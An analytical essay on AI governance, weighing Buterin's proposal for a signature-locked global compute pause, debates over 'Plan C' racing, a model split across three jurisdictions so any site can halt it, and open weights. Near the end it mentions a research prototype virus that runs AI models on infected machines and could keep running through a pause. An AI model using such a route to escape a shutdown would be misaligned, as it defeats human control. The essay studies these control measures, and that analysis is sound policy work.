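Buterin's fifth claim is that merely having the switch would do little harm to developers. This seems right financially, as long as a pause is unlikely in any given year.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. A decentralist who accepts this view would worry that every owner of an industrial chip loses some freedom on the day the lock is installed. A partial answer is that the signers wouldn't be interfering with anyone in particular, and rules could limit when they may stop signing. But those rules would only be promises by the signers, because the chips would enforce nothing except the need for a signature.

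A more practical concern is that emergency powers tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force 45 years later because every president had renewed it. Britain brought back its income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament still renews it annually. Someone had to act to keep both measures going, but a compute pause would continue if the signers did nothing, which makes it unusually easy to prolong. Chips that need fewer signatures to run the longer a pause lasts would mostly solve this for a single pause.

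That leaves the standing ability to pause, which could last for decades. It would fade if manufacturers stopped adding the lock to new chips. With compute growing 2.6-fold and owners retiring 15% of their older chips each year, locked chips would fall to a tenth of the world's compute in about two years. So it makes sense for the law requiring the lock to expire every few years unless legislatures renew it. They might renew it out of habit, but they would have to do so in public.

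The switch therefore violates d/acc's decentralist principle as stated, because it gives power to central authorities. It does less damage to the principle's purpose, which is to stop anyone from ruling over everyone else, since the power is crude and can't easily be used against particular people. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad the alternatives are, and Buterin has critics on both sides.

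### Too much control, or too little?

In April 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted a debate between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, who helped start effective accelerationism and runs the chip company Extropic. According to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), they discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, the risks of concentrated power, and who benefits as AI gets stronger.

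Accelerationists generally doubt that anyone can steer AI well. They argue that nobody predicted most of its current uses, so a committee that stops it will give up benefits it can't foresee. They also think the worst outcome is a few organizations controlling the best AI while everybody else has to ask permission, and a global switch looks to them like a step in that direction. They would rather see many AIs, controlled by many different people, keeping one another in check.

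The argument about steering counts somewhat against the switch. Signers need to know only whether there is an emergency, not which technologies are best, but the whole world would lose weeks or months of AI in a mistaken pause.

The argument about power is weaker. Buterin replies that spreading AI without caring about defence may prevent a dictatorship by one particular group, but leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone becoming everyone's permanent protector. If a thousand people can each make a plague, it doesn't help much that none of them is in charge, because many AIs can keep each other in check only if defending is reasonably easy.

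The opposite objection is that one or two years is far too short. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, the cryptographer Wei Dai thinks it likely that at least one of several serious risks can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a much longer pause, perhaps of several decades. For example, treating AI systems well may require an understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have sought for a very long time. Dai also suspects that the economics of advanced AI may favour concentrated power so strongly that there is no good solution, a concern that decentralists can't easily dismiss.

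But a pause that long could not exempt consumer hardware. If gaming cards kept getting 40% faster every year, a single card would match about 170 of today's H100s after 20 years, ten times MIRI's limit for a whole cluster. Governments would have to put locks in home computers or stop companies from making faster ones. Anyone convinced by Dai therefore has to choose between a pause that is too short and controls that Buterin calls dystopian.

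### The argument over "Plan C"

*Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin's essay of 28 November 2026, returns to the question of who should be trusted with a pause. He wrote it in reply to the blogger Scott Alexander and claims only "medium confidence" in it.

"SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for a strategy he opposes. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a definition of the strategy, which says that safety-minded companies and countries should stop developing advanced AI, and safety-minded employees should quit, whatever everyone else does. Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen. He thinks a large part of humanity's chance of surviving lies in the other plans, which he groups as Plan C, and that those plans get worse if the careful people all leave.

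In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the companies that care about safety race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They use their lead to make one AI as safe as they can, then release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Buterin's objection is partly moral. Alexander once wrote that logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anybody. From this, Buterin concludes that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because racing works just as well for a company with bad values, and every company thinks its own values are good. He says that Plan C is in practice the same as a cruder plan in which America wins the race and tells everyone else what to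 do.

Plan C also faces practical objections. It assumes that a powerful AI can be made safe and that the leader can stay in control under enormous pressure, according to EconoTimes. If several laboratories adopted the plan, each might see the others' progress as a threat and speed up. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds that national schemes for sharing AI's wealth would mostly benefit citizens of the country where the company operates, and most people live somewhere else.

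Alexander replies that he wants the same things Buterin does (part of his reply appears in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). His first choice is a mutual pause, and his second is a pause among the safety-minded companies. But he doesn't accept that the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert, and he would like every country to disarm but wouldn't ask one to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

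Pace thinks these are the wrong analogies. One of his own is a militia that plans to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, arrest the cartels, and then restore democracy. A government that had just stopped the cartels would be very unlikely to reward the militia.

Pace's version is closer to the truth if the careful company's AI is itself likely to cause a disaster; otherwise Alexander's is. Suppose a careful company's superintelligence has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and a careless company's has a 60% chance. If the careful company has an even chance of winning, joining the race lowers the overall risk from 60% to 45%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises each company's risk by 15 percentage points, the overall risk is back at 60%. Plan C depends on how much safer the careful company is compared with how much its presence speeds up the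 race, and nobody has good estimates of either.

The economist Nicholas Decker argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that safety measures take money and time, so a company can adopt them only if it is ahead. If the leaders stopped now, he says, those behind would catch up and take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says it didn't influence his views.) Buterin objects that every company in the race can make this argument.

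A less drastic unilateral pause would address some of these worries. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading laboratory stop capabilities research, move its staff to safety and products, and resume it if nobody follows. He admits that companies would find such conditions hard to act on, because they would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others had stopped.

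Buterin's switch would make much of this argument unnecessary. With a lock in every industrial chip, no company would have to stop first or guess what its rivals were doing. It would be one way to carry out Alexander's first choice, and Buterin can support it while rejecting Plan C because the racers wouldn't control the switch. But he blames Plan C on "small-coalition" thinking, in which a few people decide for everybody, and three signers acceptable to Washington and Beijing would also be a fairly small coalition. People in Nigeria or Brazil might not see much difference. The lock doesn't exist yet, so Alexander's question about what careful people should do in the meantime still needs an answer.

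### A model that no single country holds

In the essay's outline, Buterin asks how he would approach AI safety if he were more worried about superintelligence and open-weight models. His "transparent sandbox", which would split a model's parameters between several jurisdictions, looks like an answer for someone with those worries.

A simple way to share control of a dangerous model is to split its layers among several sites. Each layer transforms the numbers produced by the one before it. A site in Zurich could hold the first third of the layers, one in Singapore the second and one in Toronto the last. The model would run only while all three sites passed their numbers along, so any one of them could stop it. This 3-of-3 rule would apply only to that model and would not affect anyone else's chips.

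The model would be slow because each token would have to travel about 32,000 km round the three cities before the model could start on the next. That takes at least 160 milliseconds in optical fibre, which limits a single line of reasoning to about six tokens a second. The sites could still serve many users by working on different requests at the same time. Slow thinking might even be an advantage in a superintelligence that people are trying to monitor.

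Keeping the model's parameters secret is harder. Whoever trained the model had all of them and could have kept a copy, so the model would have to be split between sites from the start of training, when the sites have to exchange far more data. A site that stole another's layers, and so held two-thirds of them, might be able to train a replacement for the rest at much less than the original cost. The sandbox could support the switch, but it would do little about a company that refused to put its models in it.

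### Would open weights spoil a later pause?

Buterin's essay also defends open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, which would give everybody a copy of the model. Critics accuse these laboratories of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) relays a CNBC report that big technology companies and national security experts want action against Chinese companies that do this. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, would "do nothing" and suggested that Americans could distill models too. Buterin finds it hard to take the term "distillation attackers" seriously. He thinks open weights reduce the closed laboratories' advantage, spread defensive tools and keep whole countries from depending on a few firms.

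Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights, but it wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, calls this position a ban in all but name. Whether it amounts to a ban depends on the test. An open model could pass a test of what it can do, but never one that required its developer to cut off abusers later.

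Open weights are a problem for the pause because its signers, who can stop chips, can't recall model files once they are released. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a prototype computer virus, built by researchers, that runs AI models on the machines it infects. A similar virus with a capable enough model could keep running on home computers during a pause.

How much this matters depends on timing. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so if a closed model reached a dangerous level of general ability in January, an open one would follow in about May. A pause in February would keep that level of ability out of public hands, at least until people found ways to get more out of the models they already had, but a pause in June would come too late. A pause could therefore still work despite open weights, but the signers would have to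 meet a deadline, and international bodies have a reputation for missing deadlines.

Open weights would also help during a pause, because people could use their home computers for defence only if they had models to run. They might also make a pause easier to negotiate. A pause tends to freeze everyone's position, so a country four months behind has less reason to refuse than one three years behind.

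The recent discoveries in cryptography show an advantage of closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses with unreleased models and could warn governments while keeping their methods secret. If someone had first found them with an open model, anyone could have repeated the work and used it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, expects AI to gain more abilities that nobody anticipated, and warns that some could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models didn't have a large lead.

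It would be odd to stop the world's chips because of some ability while letting people publish models that have it. The simplest fix is to use one test for both, so that developers can release only models below the level that would trigger a pause. But someone would then have to enforce that limit, and this power is more selective than the switch and much closer to what d/acc was meant to prevent. The alternative is to leave publishing free and pause several months earlier, on weaker evidence and with more false alarms. That seems the better choice for a decentralist, particularly if the first pause lasts only a week.
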